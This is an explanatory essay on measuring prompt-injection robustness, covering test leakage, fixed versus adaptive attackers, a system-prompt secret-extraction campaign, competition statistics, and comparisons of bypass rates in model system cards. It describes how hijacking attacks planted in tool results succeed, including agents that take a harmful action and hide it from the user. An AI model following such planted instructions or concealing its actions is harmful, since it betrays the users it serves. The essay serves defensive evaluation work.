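Leakage occurs when information about the test attacks reaches the people or the training process that built the defence. It happens when a developer reports the score on attacks they read while editing the prompt. It can also happen, less obviously, when the test attacks are different but come from the same source as those used to build the defence, because attacks from one source often share phrasing, length and formatting.

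*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect harmful prompts from an LLM's internal activations. It used 18 datasets, some of attacks and some of harmless text. In the standard test, the classifier was trained on part of the pooled data and tested on the rest. In the stricter test, it was tested on a dataset excluded from its training. The measure was the chance that the classifier would score a random attack above a random harmless prompt. This chance was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher in the standard test than in the stricter one, depending on the LLM.

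Part of the explanation is that the classifiers had learned to recognise datasets. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. If a dataset contains only attacks, recognising the dataset is enough to classify every prompt in it correctly. Someone writing a system prompt can make a similar mistake by banning a phrase that happens to recur in one collection of attacks.

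A model trained against one attack method can remain vulnerable to others. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG. It also withstands other attacks that try to force the same opening words in its reply, but it is still vulnerable to a method in which an LLM rewrites the whole request.

A random split of the battery is therefore not enough. The shop should first remove near-duplicates, then hold out whole sources as well as whole templates. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, describes an evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets, leaves out one dataset at a time, and uses the same detector threshold for all of them. Benchmark organisers can also separate training attacks from test attacks from the start. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* says that AI developers receive attacks on their own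 models to train defences, while a portion is held out for testing.

An application's developer cannot prevent one kind of leakage, because the model's developer may have trained on any public set of test attacks. Such training inflates the score of every application built on the model. It distorts a comparison of two system prompts on that model less, since both get the same advantage, but high scores leave less room to measure an improvement.

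### From 11% to 81%

Attacks can overfit too, if the tester refines them on the same tasks used to measure their success. CAISI avoided this in an experiment published in January 2025. It tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which withstood known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version.

CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against this model on a random subset of Workspace's user tasks, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack in the existing battery. CAISI doesn't give the number of held-out tasks, but even with 20, a 70-point gap would be far too large to be due to chance.

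The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and the chat program Slack. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the particular application. But all four environments belong to the same test framework, so the result is weaker evidence about applications built in other ways.

The experiment doesn't show whether the red team found weaknesses peculiar to the new Sonnet or wrote attacks that were stronger than the old battery and would have beaten most models of the time. Running the same attacks on models the team had not worked with would help to distinguish these explanations. Later evidence suggests that both happen. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a 2026 follow-up, some families of attack carried over between models. Attacks that had beaten robust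 models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so its 81% should not be used as an estimate for current models. CAISI describes newer models as increasingly robust to known static attacks, yet participants in that competition hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

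### Attackers that adapt to an added defence

CAISI's red team adapted its attacks to a model, and other researchers have adapted theirs to defences added around a model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this process so that others can repeat it. An LLM proposes a planted text, the test counts how many different user requests that text hijacks, and the LLM uses the count to write the next text. The LLM is not told which defence is running. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and report each defence's results for both fixed and adaptive attacks.

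On GPT-4o mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attacker raised the rate against four of them. Against PIGuard, an input filter, it rose from 0% to 28.0%. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent's actions and so doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Adaptive attacks also succeeded much more often when the user's request let the retrieved text determine the action, so a test set with only precise requests would not reveal this weakness.

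*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, on the small model Qwen3-4B, defences with low bypass rates under fixed attacks, including MELON and PIGuard, had rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, but they warn that these rates are not necessarily comparable across defences.

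### Nine configurations and 500 rounds

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them in rounds of ten attacks. After each round, the attacker used the replies to plan the next. Both the attacker and the application used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

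A program scored each reply by searching it for exact text. Each secret it found added 0.30 to the score, and the assistant's name or a long phrase from the prompt added a little. Campaigns against the defended configurations ran until a reply scored 0.9, the equivalent of all three secrets, or until round 500.

| Configuration | Round in which a reply reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 or earlier |
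| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's message as data | 84 |
| Ranked priorities for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Not reached; highest score 0.10 |
| Output filter | Not reached; highest score 0 |
| All defences, with the output filter | Not reached; highest score 0 |

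The length of the test greatly affected the result. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the assistant leaked in only 0.4% of the first 250 attacks, and the worst leak was a single phrase, but by round 277 the attacker had the secrets. The exact order of the defences is less certain, because the published result for each is a single breaking point. Another campaign might easily reverse the order of the two that broke at rounds 247 and 277.

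Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually failed and that only output filtering worked. But when they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, and none scored above 0.10. A whole secret scores 0.30, so no reply in that campaign contained a whole secret word for word.

The output filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than a zero leak count suggests. The filter blocked replies containing text from the system prompt, and the scorer counted a leak only if it found such text, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed however good the attacker was. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss secrets that the model rewords or encodes. The filter reliably stopped exact copies, which is useful, but the experiment can't show whether the secrets leaked in another form.

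The number of attacks is also unclear. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they describe six campaigns of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000. Each attack built on earlier replies, so the attacks were not independent. By Kaur's way of counting, the six campaigns are six trials, and all six failing is consistent with up to 39% of such campaigns succeeding. If 15,000 attacks had been independent, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.02%.

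Six of the seven authors work at Swept AI, a company that offers this kind of testing. The paper recommends keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences. The company benefits if developers believe that short tests mislead and model-based defences fail, so an independent replication would be useful. Its advice to enforce important rules in ordinary code does match that of researchers with no commercial interest.

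### The case for a fixed battery and the case for an adaptive test

A fixed battery is repeatable, so the shop can run the same attacks on every version of its prompt, compare the results attack by attack, and find out within an hour if a new sentence has made an old attack work again. Another team can check the result by running the same battery. Bad results are also easy to interpret, since an application that fails against published attacks will fail against anyone who can copy them. Results from an adaptive test are harder to compare, because if the attacker needs 40 rounds one month and 90 the next, the defence may have improved or the attacker may have been unlucky.

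An adaptive test is closer to a real attack than a fixed set is, because a real adversary won't stop at attacks the developer already knows. It can find weaknesses that nobody has thought to include in a fixed set, and the results from CAISI and AutoDojo show how much such a set can miss. If an adaptive attack succeeds, the developer knows that the defence can be bypassed, but a failed attack may be due to either a strong defence or a weak tester.

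The bypass rates from these tests depend heavily on the tester's budget and skill. Gemini 4 Argon's bypass rate was 13% or 34%, depending on the number of queries. A small implementation error can change the result just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 with 100 harmful requests and got a success rate of 91%. A version that mishandled one invisible character reached only 63% and produced no error message, so a tester using it would have reported that the model was much safer.

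Differences in scores can also come from the attacker's ability rather than the defender's. When Deep and colleagues compared three undefended models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. But each model was attacking itself, so Claude may be harder to attack or may be a less effective attacker.

Comparing results across papers is harder still. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* attributes this to a lack of reproducible implementations. On the same 80 scenarios, its own attacker broke six and an existing one broke two. That difference could be chance, however many scenarios both attackers broke (the exact McNemar *p* is at least 0.125). Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate.

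### Reporting both results

A combined design runs the fixed battery and an adaptive attacker on the same application and reports the two results separately, because their average would not measure a clearly defined quantity. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for the adaptive part, in which the attacker knows the defence's rules. The tester reports how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the system still does compared with an undefended one, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the defence slows it down. The protocol also defines in advance what a high or low success rate would mean.

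These invented figures show what the shop might report for two versions of its prompt. The developer read only the first set of attacks while editing.

| Test | Old prompt withstood | New prompt withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attacks read while editing | 80% | 97% |
| 200 held-out attacks from the same sources | 80% | 90% |
| 200 recent attacks from other sources | 75% | 83% |
| 20 goals, adaptive attacker, up to 50 attempts each | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

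The old prompt does equally well on the first two sets, so they are probably about equally hard. The new prompt's advantage shrinks from 17 points to 10 on the held-out attacks, probably because the developer tuned it to the attacks they had read. Both prompts do worse on the recent attacks, which suggests they are harder, but the new prompt keeps most of its advantage.

The last row is much less encouraging. An attacker with 50 attempts still achieved 12 of the 20 goals against the new prompt. The prompt blocked the other 8, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 61%, so the gain of two goals could easily be luck. For a fair comparison, the shop has to let the attacker start afresh on each version with the same model, budget and knowledge. Replaying the attacks that beat the old prompt would only test the new one against another fixed battery.

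Those attacks are still worth saving because the shop can add them to its regression tests and catch the same weakness if it returns. Once a developer has read them, though, they belong in the first row.

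## Scores from public competitions and developers' reports

Many of the bypass rates that people quote for well-known models come from public competitions, where people attack the models for prizes, or from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition mentioned in the last section, in which participants hijacked all 13 frontier models. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

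The competition had 41 scenarios, though the reported rates leave out four from a trial round. In each scenario, an AI agent is partway through a job for a user, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the participant controls one piece of text that the agent is about to read. The participant can see the conversation so far and knows which harmful action to bring about. In most scenarios, an attack succeeds only if a program confirms that the agent took the action and a model judge finds that the agent's final message to the user gives no hint of it.

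The second condition, that the model conceals the harmful action, makes the rates lower than many readers would expect. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%. Opus 4.5 concealed it 24% of the time, so its reported 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The shop loses the money even if its assistant admits to issuing a forbidden refund, so it would care more about the harmful-action rates of 16% and 2%.

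### Low rates and universal failure

A model counts as broken after one successful attempt, even if it withstands 99.5% of attempts. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, of which 0.5%, or about 60, succeeded. The result that every model failed is therefore weak evidence about any one model, and it depends on how long people kept trying.

The results for Opus 4.5 look much worse when measured by scenario instead of by attempt, since participants broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. They would have broken it in about 30 if the scenarios had been equally hard and had received equal numbers of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

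The rate also depends on what people choose to attack. Suppose the shop holds its own competition with two goals. Attempts to get an illicit discount succeed 10% of the time, and attempts to get the customer list succeed 0.1% of the time. If participants make 900 of 1,000 attempts on the discount, the overall rate is 9.0%. If they make 900 on the customer list, it is 1.1%. The assistant is the same in both cases, and a larger prize for the customer list could be enough to shift attempts to it from the discount.

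Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Most models attracted a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, so the ranking is less likely to reflect only which models got the most attention. These steps didn't even out the attempts across scenarios, though, and participants who found a working attack could reuse it on other models.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they made about 68,000 submissions. The success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The 3.2% figure includes casual probing and counts unsubmitted successes as failures. The 12.8% figure excludes most of the attempts that participants could see had failed.

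Dziemian and colleagues report 95% intervals for three types of agent: 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, 2.96% to 3.31% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.41% to 2.62% for coding agents. Intervals this narrow make sense only if the attempts are independent. But participants learned from each reply, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One participant supplied all 63 versions of a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The number of participants (464) is therefore a better guide to the amount of independent evidence than the number of attempts (272,000).

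Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. I think that claim is too strong, because a stronger attacker could do better with the same information. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the competition. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

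### How successful attacks became a benchmark

Nobody can repeat a competition exactly, so Dziemian and colleagues built a fixed benchmark from its successful attacks. They took up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on every model. The rates went up by a factor of five or six:

| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
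| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Attack success rates were higher on the benchmark than in the competition because the competition rate includes every failed attempt, whereas the benchmark contains only attacks that worked at least once on some model. Many of those attacks had first succeeded by chance, and some failed when rerun on the same model. The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse on the benchmark, at 53% and 51%.

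A model's score on such a benchmark depends on which models the attacks first succeeded against. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, only 1.6% of the total, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. More attacks succeed against weak models, so when up to nine are sampled per combination, the benchmark consists mostly of attacks that a strong model can withstand.

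A model that took part in the competition is also at a disadvantage when compared with a newer one, because some of the attacks were written for it. Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% corresponds to about 67 successful attacks. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, so 22 or more of the 67 probably came from the 44 that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5. Without those, its rate would have been at most about 1.7%.

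Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a related but different set, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Gray Swan, the UK and US government institutes, Anthropic and other developers built it from 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. They picked attacks that had worked on many of the models in the competition. This avoids filling the set with attacks that only work on weak models, but it also excludes attacks that exploit a peculiarity of one model, which an attacker who studied that model would look for.

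The IPI benchmark replaced the older Gray Swan benchmark, on which Opus 4.5 had failed in 63% of scenarios within 100 attempts. Anthropic retired the older benchmark because its newer models scored at or near the maximum, so the results no longer distinguished between them. Anthropic describes the new scenarios as more varied and realistic, and they include agents that operate a computer through its screen. The new test gives useful results with fewer attempts, and Anthropic now reports rates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

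Anthropic ran both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on the new benchmark. Opus 5 scored 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2.0% can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 63% because both the attacks and the number of attempts changed.

The improvement over Opus 4.8 is based on very few successes. If each attack ran once, 0.2% of 1,130 is about two successes and 0.5% is about six. Even if both attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 also succeeded against Opus 4.8, the exact McNemar *p* would be 0.125. If the rates at 15 attempts are averages over the 28 scenarios, the differences there are also small, since 2.0% is about half a scenario and 5.5% is about one and a half. Opus 5 may well be more robust than Opus 4.8, and the other tests in the system card are much stronger evidence for that.

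### Claude Opus 5 in coding, on a computer and in a browser

Anthropic also tests its models separately in each kind of product. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts:

| Product surface | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
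| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

The first two rows have almost the same rate per attempt, but the successes were much more concentrated in the computer scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successes there came from one of the 14 scenarios, while the roughly 45 successes in coding were spread over 13 scenarios, a third of the total. Fixing the one weak computer scenario would bring the rate for the computer scenarios to zero, while the coding agent has many small weaknesses.

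The computer test also had only 14 scenarios, so it gives an imprecise estimate of the true rate. The 95% interval for one in 14 is 1% to 31%.

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes that inspect what the agent's tools return and flag anything that resembles a planted instruction. The safeguard in the browser test is "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block the agent's own actions. The probes seem to have helped Opus 5 in coding, but some of the other results look noisy. For Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the number of broken coding scenarios rose from 8 to 11 of 40 when the probes were on. A filter that only blocks attacks shouldn't make an agent easier to hijack, so the rise is probably due to luck in the attacker's 200 attempts. Differences of two or three scenarios between other models may also be due to luck.

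The gains over Opus 4.8 are far too large for that explanation. In coding, Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03% of attempts and in 23 of 40 scenarios. In the browser, it failed on 31.5% of attempts and in 81 of 129 scenarios. The coding comparison may still overstate Opus 5's advantage, because the automated attacker, Shade, had practised these scenarios on earlier models before attacking the newest ones. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, Shade had more practice against it than against Opus 5. For the computer test, Anthropic says the attacker practised directly on the test cases.

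Extended thinking also affects the results, but not in a consistent direction. With thinking on, Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, compared with 38 with it off, but in 81 of 129 browser scenarios, compared with 60. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same thinking setting. Most models in the public competition had thinking turned off.

The same model can have a low bypass rate on one surface and a very high rate on another. According to VentureBeat, no attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding when Anthropic released it in February 2026. When the model operated a computer without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

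### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

In the browser test with auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, each of which was attempted ten times. If those attempts, about 1,290 in all, were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. But attempts at the same scenario are closely related, so it is safer to count scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% of scenarios broken within ten attempts. Opus 5 also scored zero with thinking off, but this adds little because the scenarios were the same.

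A bound of 2.3% is a good result, but it is weaker than the title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 129 scenarios would still produce no failures 27% of the time. Opus 4.8 with auto mode failed in one scenario, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero failures, so auto mode probably contributed more to the result than the new model did.

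The bound also applies only to these attacks, which professional red-teamers wrote, and to attackers with ten attempts. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always saw the planted text. That makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where an agent may never open the page that contains it.

Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, which always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off. The table reports results with no safeguards and with auto mode, but not with the probes alone, so someone who uses Cowork without auto mode can expect a rate anywhere between 0% and 3.70%. The table also doesn't report how many legitimate tasks were completed, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted.

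### Different batteries, different rankings

Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model, does worse than Opus 5 on one test and better on another:

| Test, with thinking and no added safeguards | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Browser, share of attempts | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% |
| Browser, scenarios broken | 11 of 129 | 9 of 129 | 71 of 129 |
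| Coding, scenarios broken | 13 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, scenarios broken | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

Opus 5's failure rate is about a third of Sonnet 5's on the IPI benchmark but four times Sonnet 5's per attempt in the browser test. Both gaps are less reliable than they look. The IPI benchmark has 28 scenarios, so the difference between 2.0% and 5.9% amounts to about one scenario. In the browser test, the two models failed in nearly the same number of scenarios, 11 and 9, and a difference of two can't be statistically significant however the failures overlapped (the exact McNemar *p* is at least 0.5). The per-attempt gap is large because attacks that worked on Opus 5 succeeded in about 40% of attempts, while those that worked on Sonnet 5 usually succeeded only once.

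Sonnet 5 therefore ranks well ahead in the browser by attempts but is close to tied by scenarios. With thinking off, the scenario counts are 15 and 7, and *p* can be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.13, depending on the overlap between them.

The results for Mythos 5 are much better evidence that rankings depend on the test battery. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are nearly equal in coding, at 8 and 7 of 40, but in the browser Mythos 5 failed in 71 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in 9, which can't be chance. The coding results alone, or the IPI benchmark alone, would give no reason to expect that gap. A single robustness figure for Mythos 5 would depend mostly on how many browser scenarios went into the average.

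OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also rank in opposite orders on two tests. On the IPI benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, the failure rates were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). These differences are less than one point and might be chance, but Luna's large disadvantage on the IPI benchmark does not appear in OpenAI's test. The two tests used different attackers and different units, since OpenAI averages over single queries instead of counting success within 15 attempts.

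### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Until recently, OpenAI published one score for indirect injection. It measured resistance to known attacks planted in connectors, the links through which ChatGPT reads other services such as email. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists four models:

| Model | Connector score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 |
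| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 |

GPT-5.5, the newest of the four models, did worse than the two before it. Its failure rate was 3.7%, about 18 times GPT-5.4's rate of 0.2%. OpenAI doesn't report the number of attacks, the number of attempts or a confidence interval. If the scores are simple proportions, a score of 0.998 requires at least 400 runs, because one failure in fewer runs would round to 0.997 or less. With 400 runs per model, failures would have risen from 1 to 15, which would very rarely happen by chance. The evidence for a real difference would be weaker if the 400 runs were repeats of a few dozen attacks.

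*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the August update of that model, gives Sol a score of 1.000 on the same test. By September OpenAI had dropped the test because recent models had saturated it. That is a fair reason to stop using it for ranking, but the shop would keep a saturated test to check for regressions, and this one had detected an apparent regression only five months earlier.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two replacements. In the first, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks from GPT-Red, up from 96.23% for the previous model. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so some of that gain may be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. OpenAI guards against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker not used in training, but it describes no such split for prompt injection.

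Astra did less well on the second replacement, which comes from Gray Swan. On 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 competitions, Astra with its safeguards on failed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large on both tests, but a reader who saw only the 99.79% would think that hardly anything gets through.

According to a VentureBeat comparison, Google and Meta had published much less by late May 2026. Google's model card for Gemini and its separate safety report included no prompt injection benchmark. Meta had no system card for a closed model, and for its open models it used AgentDojo, with 97 tasks. Neither company showed how the rate grows with repeated attempts. The Opus 5 card fills part of the gap by reporting Anthropic's tests of other companies' models on the IPI benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts,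 the best result for a model from another developer. Anthropic also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns against comparing it with the rest, because it was one of the models people attacked to produce the benchmark.

### Which figures can be compared

Three of the figures above are about 96%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on connectors, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and Opus 5 without safeguards withstood 96.30% of attempts in the browser. The details of the tests show that this agreement is a coincidence.

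| Test | Unit | Attempts | Attacker | Safeguards | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Attempt | As many as people liked | 464 people | Not stated | Program, usually with a model |
| IPI benchmark, Anthropic | Scenario | 1, 10 or 15 | 1,130 saved attacks | None for Claude; unknown for others | Not stated |
| IPI attacks, OpenAI | Scenario | 1, 10 or 15 | 1,810 saved attacks | On for Astra | Not stated |
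| Coding, Anthropic | Attempt and scenario | 200 | Shade, practised on earlier models | Off and on | Not stated |
| Operating a computer, Anthropic | Attempt and scenario | 200 | Shade, practised on the test cases | Off and on | Not stated |
| Browser, Anthropic | Attempt and scenario | 10 | Professional red-teamers | Off and on | Program |
| Connectors, OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Known attacks | Not stated | Not stated |
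| GPT-Red, OpenAI | Query | Average over queries | Automated attacker | Not stated | Not stated |

Figures from the same row are usually comparable, provided the settings match. Figures from different rows almost never are. Here are the pairs that readers are most likely to put side by side:

| Pair | Comparable? |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 (2.0%) and Opus 4.8 (5.5%) on the IPI benchmark | Yes. Anthropic used the same attacks and no safeguards for both. |
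| Opus 5 in the browser with auto mode (0%) and without it (3.70%) | Yes. |
| Opus 5 (2.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%) on the IPI benchmark | Mostly. Sol may have had safeguards and Opus 5 had none. |
| Astra (8.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (27.0%) on OpenAI's larger set | Mostly. OpenAI doesn't say whether Sol's safeguards were on. |
| Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%) | No. The attacks and the safeguards differ. |
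| Opus 5 in the browser (96.30% withstood) and GPT-5.5 on connectors (0.963) | No. Almost everything differs. |

In the third pair, it is fairly certain that Opus 5 is more robust than Sol, despite the uncertainty about safeguards. If OpenAI's service did block some attacks, Sol would have done even worse without that help. The size of the difference is much less certain. Anthropic describes Sol as ten times as likely to fall to an attacker, but Opus 5's failures amount to only about half a scenario out of 28, so one more scenario in which it was weak would have cut the ratio to less than four.

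Sol was tested on both versions, but its scores are a doubtful basis for comparing Opus 5 with Astra. Sol failed 20.0% of the time on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's. Scaling Astra's 8.5% down by the same ratio gives about 6.3%, which would make Opus 5 three times as robust. This assumes that the extra attacks in the larger set raise every model's rate in proportion, and the reversals above are a good reason to doubt that. Running both models on the same attacks, with safeguards off and then on, would show which is more robust.

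For a shop choosing a model, the most relevant of these tests is the IPI benchmark, which includes agents that use tools and read untrusted text. Its rates could help the shop narrow the list to two or three models. The shop would still need to run its own battery of tests on each one, because the benchmark doesn't cover the shop's system prompt, tools or discount limit.

### Who chooses and runs the tests

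Developers select most of these tests, run many of them, and decide what to publish. Anthropic says it ran most of Opus 5's evaluations itself. It also designed the browser test, and OpenAI designed the connector test and GPT-Red. The public competition was more independent, but the UK institute and several developers sponsored it and helped design the scenarios. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote the paper.

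A developer can therefore make its results look better without publishing false figures. It can test its own model with safeguards on and a rival's with them off, report results per attempt instead of per scenario, or drop a benchmark after a bad result. The cards discussed here don't prove that any developer did so, and they include some unflattering results. Anthropic published the 29.7% for Mythos 5 and reported that Sonnet 5 did better than its newer model in the browser. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor.

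In-house testing also has advantages. A developer can test a model before release and switch individual safeguards on and off. GPT-Red's 84%, compared with 13% for people, suggests that a developer can also build attackers that outsiders can't match. But outsiders have no way to check the results. OpenAI could easily help by stating the number of attacks behind each score, and Anthropic by giving the successes for each scenario. Dziemian and colleagues have released the competition's test software but only 95 of its attacks, all from one open-weight model, and offer to run the full set on request. Publishing every attack would make independent checks easier, but it would also give the attacks to people who might use them and let developers train on the test.

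Earlier Anthropic cards also included results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it was still setting up the bounty for that model and promised to add the results later.
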